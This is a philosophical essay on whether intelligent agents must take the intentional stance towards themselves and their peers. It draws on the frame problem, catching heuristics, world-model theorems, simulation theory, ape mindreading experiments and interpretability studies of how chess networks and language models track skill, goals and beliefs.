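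The support is limited. The agent has to keep a record of what it is going to do and usually follow it, but it need not regard the record as an intention or itself as having beliefs. A timetable could serve part of the same purpose. One reason it takes so little computation to predict the agent's behaviour from its intentions is that the agent carries them out. A predictor has no such control over a peer and usually has to infer what the peer intends.

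### Does the argument go in a circle?

Dennett's rules for taking the intentional stance rely on relevance twice. The predictor assumes that the target believes the truths relevant to its interests, and then considers only those implications of its beliefs that are relevant to its situation. R2D1 failed at the task of finding the relevant implications.

To predict what R1 will do, an observer must pick out the relevant fact from everything R1 knows, including where the bomb is, what colour the walls are and how many wheels the wagon has. An observer who sees that the bomb's position matters will expect a rational robot to lift the battery off the wagon, or to remove the bomb first. This prediction is wrong, because R1 never concludes that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along too. So the intentional stance requires the target, as well as the predictor, to be reasonably good at judging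 what is relevant. To foresee that R1 will blow itself up, the observer would need to know something about its design.

This would make the speed-up argument circular if it were meant to explain how agents solve the relevance problem. Someone might claim, for example, that an agent avoids having to examine everything it knows by describing the world in terms of beliefs and desires. The description would then depend on the ability it was supposed to explain.

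Dennett does not make this claim. He writes in *Cognitive Wheels* that he has no solution, and he criticises explanations of this type. One such explanation is that a child who has been spanked for taking cookies stops taking them because the idea of cookies now leads to the idea of pain. This does not explain why the idea of pain makes her hold back rather than recite a poem. Dennett compares philosophers who stop at this point to someone who explains a conjuring trick by saying that the magician only *appears* to saw the lady in half. The meanings of the ideas determine what ought to happen next, but not the mechanism that makes it happen.

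The six steps of the speed-up argument are not circular. They lead to the conclusion that an agent needs an intentional description of its peers, and none of them explains where the agent gets its sense of relevance. An ability can be necessary and still depend on another, just as a stranger may need a map to cross a city in time and also need to be able to read it.

The objection does show that the argument leaves out the time needed to judge which beliefs are relevant. The negotiator in the earlier example had 0.6 seconds to predict the reaction to each of ten replies. If it takes half a second to work out which of the other person's beliefs matter, only a tenth of a second is left to work out what the person will do. If the negotiator has to go through everything the other person might believe, there is no speed-up at all. Step 5 therefore needs the extra premise that the predictor can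 already judge quickly what is relevant to its target.

The premise is plausible for people. Anyone who acts in time must be able to judge relevance fairly well for their own decisions, and they may be able to use their own mind as a guide to what matters to others. The philosopher Jane Heal argued that Fodor's point that anything could be relevant supports the view that people understand one another this way, rather than by applying a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Wilkerson replied that Fodor's point is a problem for both views.

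The extra premise is harder to accept for every possible intelligent being. A being might quickly judge what is relevant to its own affairs but poorly judge what is relevant to those of a peer with different interests. It would then need another way to predict that peer, even if an intentional description were the shortest.

### Where the relevance problem stands

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, argues that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of solution by trying to design symbols whose formal relations match the relations between their meanings. Her example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you bring a gift. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in countless different words, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words may not be an invitation if the colleague is a friend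 who wants advice on how to invite someone else. So the rule does not link specific sights and sounds to specific movements.

Miracchi concludes that computation by itself can only imitate sensitivity to meaning, and only in tightly controlled conditions. She compares intelligence to the control of body temperature, in which several mechanisms compensate for one another and coordinate with the body and its surroundings to keep the temperature steady. She recommends starting with simple robots and studying how computation, body and environment can together produce an agent that responds to what is relevant.

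Miracchi's example shows that a list of physical triggers would not work, but it doesn't rule out every other kind of computation. Large language models are computational systems without bodies, and they can recognise an invitation in most of its wordings and tell it apart from a request for advice. She might reply that they only imitate understanding it. This makes little difference to the speed-up argument, because an agent that has to act in time needs the right information and not a particular kind of understanding.

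Language models process all of their input rather than solving the relevance problem by ignoring most of it. In the standard design, a model compares each piece of its input, called a token, with all the earlier ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) notes that the context, the input a model can take at one time, has grown from about 4,000 tokens to more than a million. A million tokens form about 500 billion pairs, the same number that would have kept R2D1 busy for 16 years. Parallel hardware makes this many comparisons practical. The much larger body of knowledge that a model acquired in training is outside the context, and the model does not go through it fact by fact.

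Even so, irrelevant material interferes with how models answer questions. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that when a question comes with an unrelated sentence, such as one about computers performing mathematical simulations efficiently, certain components of the model attend to that sentence and give less direct support to the correct answer. A person asked about the capital of France would ignore such a sentence.

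The damage is greater when the irrelevant material resembles the answer. *The First Drop of Ink* varied how much of a long context consisted of hard distractors, which are passages that look useful but are not. Most of the loss in performance came with the first ten per cent, and adding more made things only slightly worse. Removing half of the distractors from a context full of them would therefore improve performance very little, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them to help much. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from theory and experiment, that a larger context is not the same as more usable memory.

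Language models also make mistakes about what changes when they reason about a series of actions. *ProRAC* (2025) classifies these errors. Some are about what stays the same, some are about indirect effects, such as the bomb coming along with the wagon, and some are about the conditions an action requires. These types correspond to three classic problems of logical AI, including the narrow frame problem. The models tested included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the error rates are out of date, though the classification may still apply.

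A written test question is also easier than R1's task in one respect, because its writer has already chosen a few facts to mention from everything true of the situation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), for instance, presents the frame problem as a prompt in ordinary language. An agent that works for hours has to select the facts itself, repeatedly, as its record of past steps grows.

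Designers of such agents face the relevance problem as a practical trade-off. According to *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent's context should contain everything the current decision requires and nothing else. These two aims conflict because adding material that might be relevant also adds material that isn't. R1 failed because it used too little of what it knew, and R1D1 failed because it considered too much.

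*CORVUS* (2026) surveys ways to manage the records of coding agents, which fill up with old commands, error messages and outdated copies of files. Some systems hide the output of earlier steps. Others have a second model remove whatever looks useless or out of date, or periodically replace the history with a short summary of what the agent has done and the current state of its work. These summaries support step 4, because they are high-level descriptions that agents use when the full record is too long to use well. But they describe files, tests and unfinished tasks, and need not mention anyone's beliefs or desires.

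A summary also has to leave things out before the agent knows what it will need. For example, an agent might fix a bug and write a summary that omits a warning about a second file. If that file breaks later, the warning may become relevant. An agent that kept the original record can search it, but only if something prompts it to look.

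## Can an agent act intelligently without such compression?

The speed-up argument concludes that any intelligent being must take the intentional stance towards itself and its peers. This conclusion would be false if an agent could act well among its peers without doing so. It might react to events instead of predicting them, look up stored answers, use its own mind as a stand-in for someone else's, live by rules that make everyone predictable, or get faster hardware.

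### Reacting instead of predicting

Someone running to catch a high ball seems to need to predict where it will land, as step 1 requires. In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The fielders ran at a speed that kept the tangent of their angle of gaze rising at a steady rate. The tangent is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

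McLeod and Dienes trace the rule to a 1968 calculation by Chapman. For a ball in free flight, the tangent rises steadily if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second horizontally and 20 upwards. Ignoring air resistance, it lands about 60 metres away after four seconds. Fielders standing still at three distances from the bat would see these tangents:

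| Distance from the bat | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 metres (too close) | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 60 metres | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 66 metres (too far) | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

If a ball flies for *T* seconds with horizontal speed *u* under gravity *g*, its height after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) and its distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the ball's elevation angle as seen from the landing point, *gt*/2*u*, which grows at a constant rate. If the fielder sees the tangent's growth speed up, they should move back, and if it slows down, they should move forward. A fielder who keeps correcting reaches the landing point just as the ball does, without having known where or when it would land.

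The fielder's angle of gaze has to rise, though popular accounts often say the fielder keeps it constant. At 60 metres it is 18 degrees after one second, 34 after two and 45 after three. McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, propose that fielders keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate. For balls hit to one side, they add a second rule about how fast the fielder turns to keep watching the ball. According to *Embodied Heuristics* (2021), various species have adapted the method to their own senses, and some use it to intercept prey. Prey animals are agents, so these predators deal with an agent without working out what it believes.

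The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, designed whole robots that react to the world directly. They moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Instead of one central model of the office, each robot had several units working side by side, each connecting perception to action. One unit might steer away from nearby obstacles, for example, while another headed for open space. (Brooks later remarked that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all, according to a historical review that is also called *Intelligence without Representation*.)

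This approach also seems to avoid the relevance problem, because a robot that stores no facts about walls and wheels has none to sort through. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports Hubert Dreyfus's view that the problem arises partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour.

But an agent can rely on reacting only if it can observe an error while there is still time to correct it. The fielder sees the ball continuously, so starting in the wrong direction does little harm. Dennett's robot R1 would discover its mistake only when the bomb exploded, and a negotiator who offers too much finds out only when the other side accepts. Dennett's invulnerable beings, who never need to predict anything, could tolerate such mistakes. The fielder's rule also only guides the catch itself. It doesn't help the fielder decide whether to go for the ball or leave it to a teammate,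 which depends on where the ball will land and who can get there first.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They present this as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model.

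The environments have a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among two or more actions, and each action leads to each next state with some probability *P*. The agent can see the whole state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can reach every state from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

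Anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can then work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and a perfect agent can handle 101 sub-goals, the estimate of *P* is within about seven percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the estimate is still within ten points, or within one point if the agent can handle 10,001 sub-goals. For rare events, the permitted error can be larger than *P*. When *P* is 0.001, the permitted error for the perfect agent with 101 sub-goals is more than four times *P*, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

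The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7. For each goal, the agent's first action commits it to making the gate open either at most *k* times in 100 pulls or more than *k* times. A capable agent will choose "more" when *k* is 50 and "at most" when *k* is 90. The value at which it switches, close to 70, gives an estimate of the probability.

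Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem strongly supports step 1 for agents with many long-range goals. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. It also doesn't count against the fielder, who has a single goal. Richens and colleagues reject an older argument for a similar conclusion, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They object that a controller that always does the same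 thing could satisfy that theorem.

The result supports the later steps much less. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to predict the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it could do so quickly. The model also covers every detailed state, without coarse-graining. The test environment had only 2,000 probabilities to learn, while everyday situations have far too many states to list. In a world that large, an agent with finite memory could meet the theorem's conditions only for goals about summaries of those states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

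Peers fit the theorem's assumptions badly. They learn, so their responses change over time. Treating everything going on in their heads as part of the state would solve this, but then the agent couldn't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Neither version requires the model to include beliefs or desires. Richens and colleagues suggest that predictive models could have evolved from simple navigation tasks in which a mistake is fatal, without any pressure from social life.

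### A table of every reply

An agent that had stored every answer in advance could predict quickly without the compression that step 4 requires. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next sentence.

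Block judged that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, although its conversation is as sensible as a person's. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The machine would still be an excellent model for predicting Aunt Bertha, and each prediction would take only a lookup.

The trouble is its size. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a more economical machine that stores just one reply to each series of remarks. Suppose each reply takes 100 bytes and engineers could store a byte on a single atom of copper. The table would then need this much copper:

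| Remarks by the other person | Replies to store | Copper needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | A hundredth of a milligram |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10,000 tonnes |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | About a seventh of the Moon's mass |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | About five million times the Sun's mass |

Block replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. Its point, he said, is "to substitute memory for intelligence". He suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but granted that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

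One could try to exclude the machine by defining intelligence as requiring compression. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Block asked whether this means avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it. If it means avoiding it, people may not count as intelligent, because their brains may also use methods that would explode on larger problems. If postponing it is enough, a table that lasts through a short test might count. This is a problem for the definition, but less so for the speed-up argument, which depends only on the practical point that no agent could store such a table to predict its peers.

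Small tables do work, and predictions from habit rely on them. A barista who remembers what 200 regular customers usually order has a table with 200 entries. The table stays small because the barista treats all of a customer's visits as the same situation, whatever the weather or the customer's mood. The table is therefore also a coarse-grained description, so it is not an exception to step 4.

### Thinking in the other person's place

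People may not need a description of how others think, because they can use their own minds as models, a process called mental simulation. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the example of a chess player who predicts an opponent's move by imagining having the opponent's beliefs and goals, using their own decision-making to reach a decision, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The rival view, called the theory-theory, is that people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, though they may be unable to state it. Heal (2003) writes in *Replication and Functionalism* that, on this view, people see one another much as they see stars or clouds, as complex objects whose hidden workings they have to guess.

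Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that such a theory would have to cover far too much. Suppose a colleague has a meeting in Leeds at nine tomorrow, has just heard that the trains are on strike, and hates driving. Most people would guess that she will travel tonight or ask to join by video. They may well know that beliefs and desires lead to action, but that doesn't tell them which considerations bear on this trip. A theory that did would have to contain a solution to the frame problem. Its defenders must suppose that the solution can be stated finitely and that everyone knows it tacitly, having learned it "at the mother's knee". Heal thinks it simpler to suppose that people think about the strike and the meeting themselves, with the same abilities they use to plan their own trips. She suggests that there may be no theory of this kind that humans could know, but does not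 try to prove it.

Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, replied with a case in which the predictor can't think the other person's thoughts. Jack, an atheist, knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He hears that, according to Pam, a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine her friend Sam's "Clear", but he has no idea whether she expects Sam to lose his Clear. Then someone tells him four more of her beliefs, including that hostile bekongs succeed unless a person has been "debinated". Jack can now work out that she does expect Sam to lose his Clear, although the words mean nothing to him.

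The example shows that a predictor need not understand the subject. But Jack still uses his own powers of inference, and Heal counts sharing the logical form of a thought as a minimal case of thinking it. The example also omits the hard part, which is picking out the four relevant beliefs, because someone else has already done that for Jack. In *Simulation, Theory and Content* (2003), Heal limits her claim to the contents of people's thoughts and allows that simulation may matter less for other aspects of their minds. Knowledge that tired people answer slowly, for example, may be theoretical.

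Mental simulation is only a partial exception to step 4. The predictor doesn't need a separate description of how the target reasons, but does need to represent how the target's beliefs and desires differ from the predictor's own. That description can be very short when the two are alike. Like Stich's account of belief, simulation leaves step 5 largely intact and works best between similar minds. Heal compares it to predicting someone's pulse after three flights of stairs by running pretend inputs through one's own heart, which gives the right answer only if the two hearts work similarly.

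This explains how a predictor might pick out what is relevant, but not how the prediction arrives early. If two people think equally fast, repeating the other's decision takes as long as making it. The speed-up then has to come from the time the target spends acting on the decision, as with the courier's deliveries, or from a head start. If the colleague won't think about Leeds until this evening, anyone who has heard about the strike can work out her decision this afternoon.

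Neither advantage helps much when there are many options. A negotiator comparing ten replies has to simulate ten reactions, while the other person has to react only to the reply the negotiator gives.

### Making people easier to predict

In the speed-up argument, the predictor takes the target as it is and looks for a short description that fits. People can also change one another until a short description fits. For example, a driver approaching a green light expects the traffic on the crossing road to wait, without knowing anything about the people in those cars.

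In *What Is Mindshaping?*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026) argues that people coordinate so much better than other primates mainly because imitation, teaching and norms have shaped them to find the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable. The usual explanation is that people are better at inferring one another's thoughts. Zawidzki objects that any observed behaviour is compatible with infinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires. The same event may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it. He thinks people can ignore most of these possibilities because they have been shaped in similar ways. They also regulate themselves to fit social roles that others can easily interpret. He told George Washington University's *Mind Games* that people mostly do what others expect because they have learned to act that way.

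Commitments have a similar effect. A supplier who would save £10,000 by delivering late but owe a £50,000 penalty will probably deliver on time, whatever their other concerns. An agent's own plans narrow its options in the same way. In all these cases, much of the compression comes from the target giving up behaviour that would be hard to predict.

Norms rule out many actions but often leave many others open. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* gives the example of a grocery store, where customers may take a cart, a basket or neither, but may not sing an aria or knock over a display of tinned tomatoes. To predict what a particular customer will buy, an agent needs to know something about them, such as what they plan to cook. Norms are also least reliable for predicting the people an agent may most need to predict, such as enemies, cheats and strangers with different customs.

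Sharing goals isn't enough to make prediction fast either. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that people could share all their possible goals and still have infinitely many. An observer would then have just as many to consider as before.

Zawidzki says the main challenge to his view is explaining how people could shape one another to meet expectations without already being able to read minds. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* raises the same doubt and also questions whether mindreading is as intractable as he assumes. Part of Zawidzki's answer, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindshaping*, is that much apparent mindreading requires only computationally light assumptions about how agents rationally pursue goals. Making those assumptions looks like a simple form of the intentional stance. If mindshaping depends on them, it reduces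 how often people need full descriptions of one another's beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that people could do without such descriptions entirely.

### Faster hardware

Step 3 assumes that the predictor has no more computing power than its target. An agent with enough extra hardware could simulate a peer in full, but only if it could also find out the peer's exact starting state, which extra speed alone would not reveal.

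Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. He notes that if it can do this for an hour, it may be able to do it for a year with the same apparatus, because it just keeps solving the same equations. The work grows in proportion to the time simulated, so there is no combinatorial explosion. There is one when an agent has to compare what would happen after each of many possible choices.

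Suppose the negotiator has a machine that simulates the other person 1,000 times as fast as real time, so that it can compute 6,000 seconds of behaviour in six seconds. It can compare the ten replies over a minute, even with one change of course halfway through, which requires simulating 3,300 seconds, but it can't handle two changes. A machine ten times as fast can handle two changes but not three, which require more than 166,000 seconds.

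Inferring goals can also require more computation than faster hardware can provide. By Zeppi and Blokpoel's figures, checking every combination of 100 possible goals would take 4 × 10¹⁷ years. Hardware a million times as fast would still take 400 billion years, almost 30 times the age of the universe.

Extra hardware is therefore most useful when the target is simple, the options are few or the deadline is distant. It gives an advantage over a peer only while the peer doesn't have it. If the peer starts making its decisions with an equally fast machine, fully simulating that machine again takes at least as long as the machine takes to decide.

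## Do animals, people and trained models use such descriptions to predict?

Animals, people and neural networks all have limited time or computing power for predicting agents, so how they do it is evidence about step 5. If many kinds of predictor describe their targets in terms of beliefs and desires, such descriptions are useful or easy to arrive at, but some other description might work just as well. A single capable predictor that didn't use beliefs and desires would refute the claim that nothing else works.

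### A variable in the middle

In 1996 the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested a way to tell mindreading from merely reading behaviour. He started from psychologist Neal Miller's point about thirst in rats. Going without water, eating dry food and being injected with salt solution each make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often and tolerate more bitter quinine in its water. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, while linking them all through thirst as an intermediate variable takes only six.

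Whiten proposes that an animal reads minds when it uses another animal's mental state as an intervening variable of this kind. An ape might sort many different cues into "she knows where the food is" and base many different responses on that. With ten cues and ten responses, the ape needs 100 links to connect every cue directly to every response, but only 20 if the links go through the variable. In general, *m* cues and *n* responses need *mn* direct links or *m* + *n* links through the variable, so the variable saves nothing when there are two of each. It also makes learning faster, because an ape that discovers an eleventh cue has to learn one new link instead of ten.

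This is a clear case of the compression that step 4 requires. It is also a coarse-graining, because the variable does not preserve which cue set it. But any intermediate variable would save as many links, whether or not it stands for a mental state. "She has faced the food", for example, would also reduce 100 links to 20.

### Rules about behaviour

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk made a similar objection in 2003 to what was then the best evidence for mindreading in chimpanzees. Brian Hare and colleagues had placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal, but the subordinate could see both and went for the hidden piece more often.

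The subordinate may have worked out what the dominant could see, or it may have followed a rule such as "stay away from food that a dominant animal has faced". Povinelli and Vonk pointed out that a mindreading chimpanzee would need the information in this rule anyway, since it can tell what others see only from where they are facing and what is in the way. Including a mental state in the explanation therefore adds no new predictions, and other experiments of this type have the same problem.

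They recommended a different design, related to one the psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed. The animal first learns from its own experience that it can see through one visor but not another, and then meets people wearing them. It has never seen anyone wear the visors before, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about what their wearers do.

In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues adapted this test for several dozen chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Some of the apes learned that they could see through a barrier from close up, while the others were given an opaque barrier that looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film while a device tracked their eyes. In the film, an actor saw an object go under one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. While the actor was there, the object was moved to the other box and then taken away. The apes that knew the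 barrier as opaque tended to look at the first box, as if they expected the actor to search there, but the other apes did not.

Because the film was the same, the difference must have come from the apes' own experience of the barrier. They therefore can't have relied on a rule learned by watching how others behave behind such barriers, though they could have used another rule about behaviour. An ape might have learned that the barrier blocks lines of sight, and combined this with a general expectation that agents return to where they last had a clear line to an object. Povinelli himself argued in 2020 that tests of this kind cannot settle the question either.

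The two explanations have become hard to tell apart because "had a clear line to the object" now supports most of the same predictions as "saw the object". For the speed-up argument, the experiment is good evidence that apes have a compact variable they can apply to a new situation. It is less clear whether that variable amounts to a belief. The apes also only had to look at a box, not decide how to act.

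### How quickly people work out beliefs

Van der Cruyssen and colleagues found that people can infer a goal about a quarter of a second after the decisive word in a sentence. People may infer beliefs less automatically. In 2006 Ian Apperly and colleagues showed adults films in which a character came to have a false belief about where an object was, then asked them an unexpected question. Viewers who had no reason to keep track of the character's belief took longer to answer questions about the belief than questions about where the object really was. The difference disappeared when the researchers told viewers to keep track of the belief.

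This suggests that people often work out what someone believes only when they need to. Cohen and German disputed this in 2009. When they asked the question sooner, viewers were not slower to answer about the belief, so people may work out beliefs without being told to and then quickly forget them.

Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems. One is fast and takes little effort, but it can follow only simple relations between an agent, an object and a place. Someone who encounters a ball in a basket *registers* it there, and will look for it there, until they encounter it somewhere else. The other handles beliefs with any content and works out how they combine with other beliefs and desires, but it is slow and needs attention and memory.

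Registrations give the right prediction in a standard false-belief story, in which somebody moves the ball while its owner is away. They fail when the prediction depends on *how* someone thinks of an object, because a registration contains the object itself and no description of it. Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with a toy that was red on one side and blue on the other, so that someone who saw one side at a time could take it for two toys. Adults could say what such a person would do, but their first glances did not show that they anticipated it. Their glances were correct in a simpler task about an object's location.

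The proposal remains disputed. Other researchers have had trouble replicating several of the studies that rely on where people look first. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks there is only one system, which does better when it can draw on working memory.

Some fast effects may have nothing to do with minds. In an experiment by Dana Samson and colleagues, adults counted the discs they could see on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a figure in the room faced only some of the discs, which suggested that they automatically took in its view. Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues later replaced the figure with an arrow and found the same slowing.

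If Apperly and Butterfill are right, people under the greatest time pressure predict others using something simpler than beliefs and desires. A negotiator with 0.6 seconds per reply might have time to register which documents the other side has seen, but not to work out what the other side thinks of them. That supports step 4 and counts against a strict reading of step 5, although registrations are close enough to beliefs that a defender could call using them a rough version of the intentional stance.

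### Do people know themselves the way they know others?

Step 6 says that an agent also has to take the intentional stance towards itself, and some evidence suggests that people do. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. In other studies, people's accounts of what had influenced them resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they apply to other people.

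Carruthers goes further and holds that people learn even about their current beliefs by interpreting themselves, using the same abilities they use on others but with more evidence, such as their inner speech. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich disagreed, and proposed a separate monitoring mechanism that takes a belief such as "it is raining" and directly produces "I believe that it is raining". This would need very little computation. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study does not show which view is right, because they tested whether people know the *causes* of their choices, and someone might not know those causes and still know directly what they believe.

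If there is such a mechanism, people can describe themselves in intentional terms without inferring anything from their own behaviour. The description would still be compressed, but they would not need a theory of agents to arrive at it.

### Networks that predict chess players

Trained networks are useful evidence because they do a limited amount of computation for each prediction, and because researchers can examine and alter their internal workings. Language models are weaker evidence in one respect, since they learn from text in which people often explain one another by beliefs and desires, and may only have learned to imitate these explanations. Networks trained only on records of chess games avoid this problem because the records contain no such explanations.

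In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network only to predict the next character in text records of 16 million online chess games. He then used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that estimates a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 per cent, so some of the difference was easy to detect from the text, but training the network raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

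A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore computed the average difference in the network's activity between games by strong and weak players, and added it to the network's activity while the network played the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the network's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9 per cent. The random opening had probably led the network to represent the players as weak and predict weak moves. In games from an ordinary starting position, adding the difference raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent.

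So a network trained to predict people's moves learned a summary of the person and used it. But that summary is the person's level of skill, not a belief or a desire.

Another network, Maia-2, predicts the moves of human chess players and receives their ratings as an input, so it does not have to infer them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder from a weak player and the best move from a strong one. The researchers trained probes for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and this hardly changed with the player's rating. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The network therefore still contained the information needed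 for the better move when it predicted the blunder.

Someone taking the intentional stance would say the player blundered because they hadn't noticed the threat. Maia-2 encodes the threat and predicts that the player won't respond to it. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether the model also represents what the player has noticed, and it may not need to for this prediction. It could simply give threats less weight when the player's rating is low. That would be closer to the design stance, with the rating as a measure of how well the player works.

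There is also some evidence about goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained on records of agents pursuing a series of subgoals in a grid world. The records did not label the subgoals, but linear probes could decode the current one from the network's deeper layers. The result shows that learning to predict can be enough for a network to represent agents' goals when, as here, designers have given the agents goals. It doesn't show that a network would find goals in targets that only loosely have them, such as the triangles that wander like devices in the experiments of Orseau and colleagues.

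### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Language models answer many questions about false beliefs correctly, and since 2024 researchers have studied what happens inside the models when they do. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models and found that probes could detect both what the main character believed and what was true. Changing the activity that the probes had identified changed the models' answers, including on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues found that the representation of the character's belief was less stable than that of reality and shifted with irrelevant changes in wording.

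In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps in more detail, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model's task is to state what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers proposed that the model first identifies which drink in the story is relevant, here the second, and only then looks back to find what that drink was.

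To test this, they ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied part of the model's internal activity from that run into its run on the original story. Copying it from a late layer made the model answer "tea". Copying it from an earlier layer made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This is what should happen if the earlier layer's activity means "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. The results were consistent across 80 stories, all chosen because the model answered them correctly.

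The researchers found a similar mechanism for sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The model marks the sentence and later uses the mark to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. This is a compact way to track who knows what, and it directly affects the model's answer.

But the mechanism might not be specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of task in Qwen2.5-14B, with some checks in Gemma-2-27B:

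- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it to Juniper Lane after she has gone. Where would she go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the picture show it?
- A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, the model had to account for something that kept its old content after the world changed. Each task also had a version in which the content was up to date, for example because Alice saw the truck move or because the program created a second name for the list instead of a copy.

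Attention heads are the components of the model that move information between parts of a text. The researchers measured how much each of the model's 1,920 heads contributed to telling the two versions apart. Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' contributions to the belief task had a correlation of 0.90 with their contributions to the code task and 0.76 with their contributions to the photograph task.

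They also took the average difference in the heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date photographs and added it to the heads while the model read stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the difference from belief stories did. The difference from Python programs had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer in other directions was weaker. When the model read Python programs, the difference from belief stories had only 36 per cent of the effect of the difference from the programs themselves.

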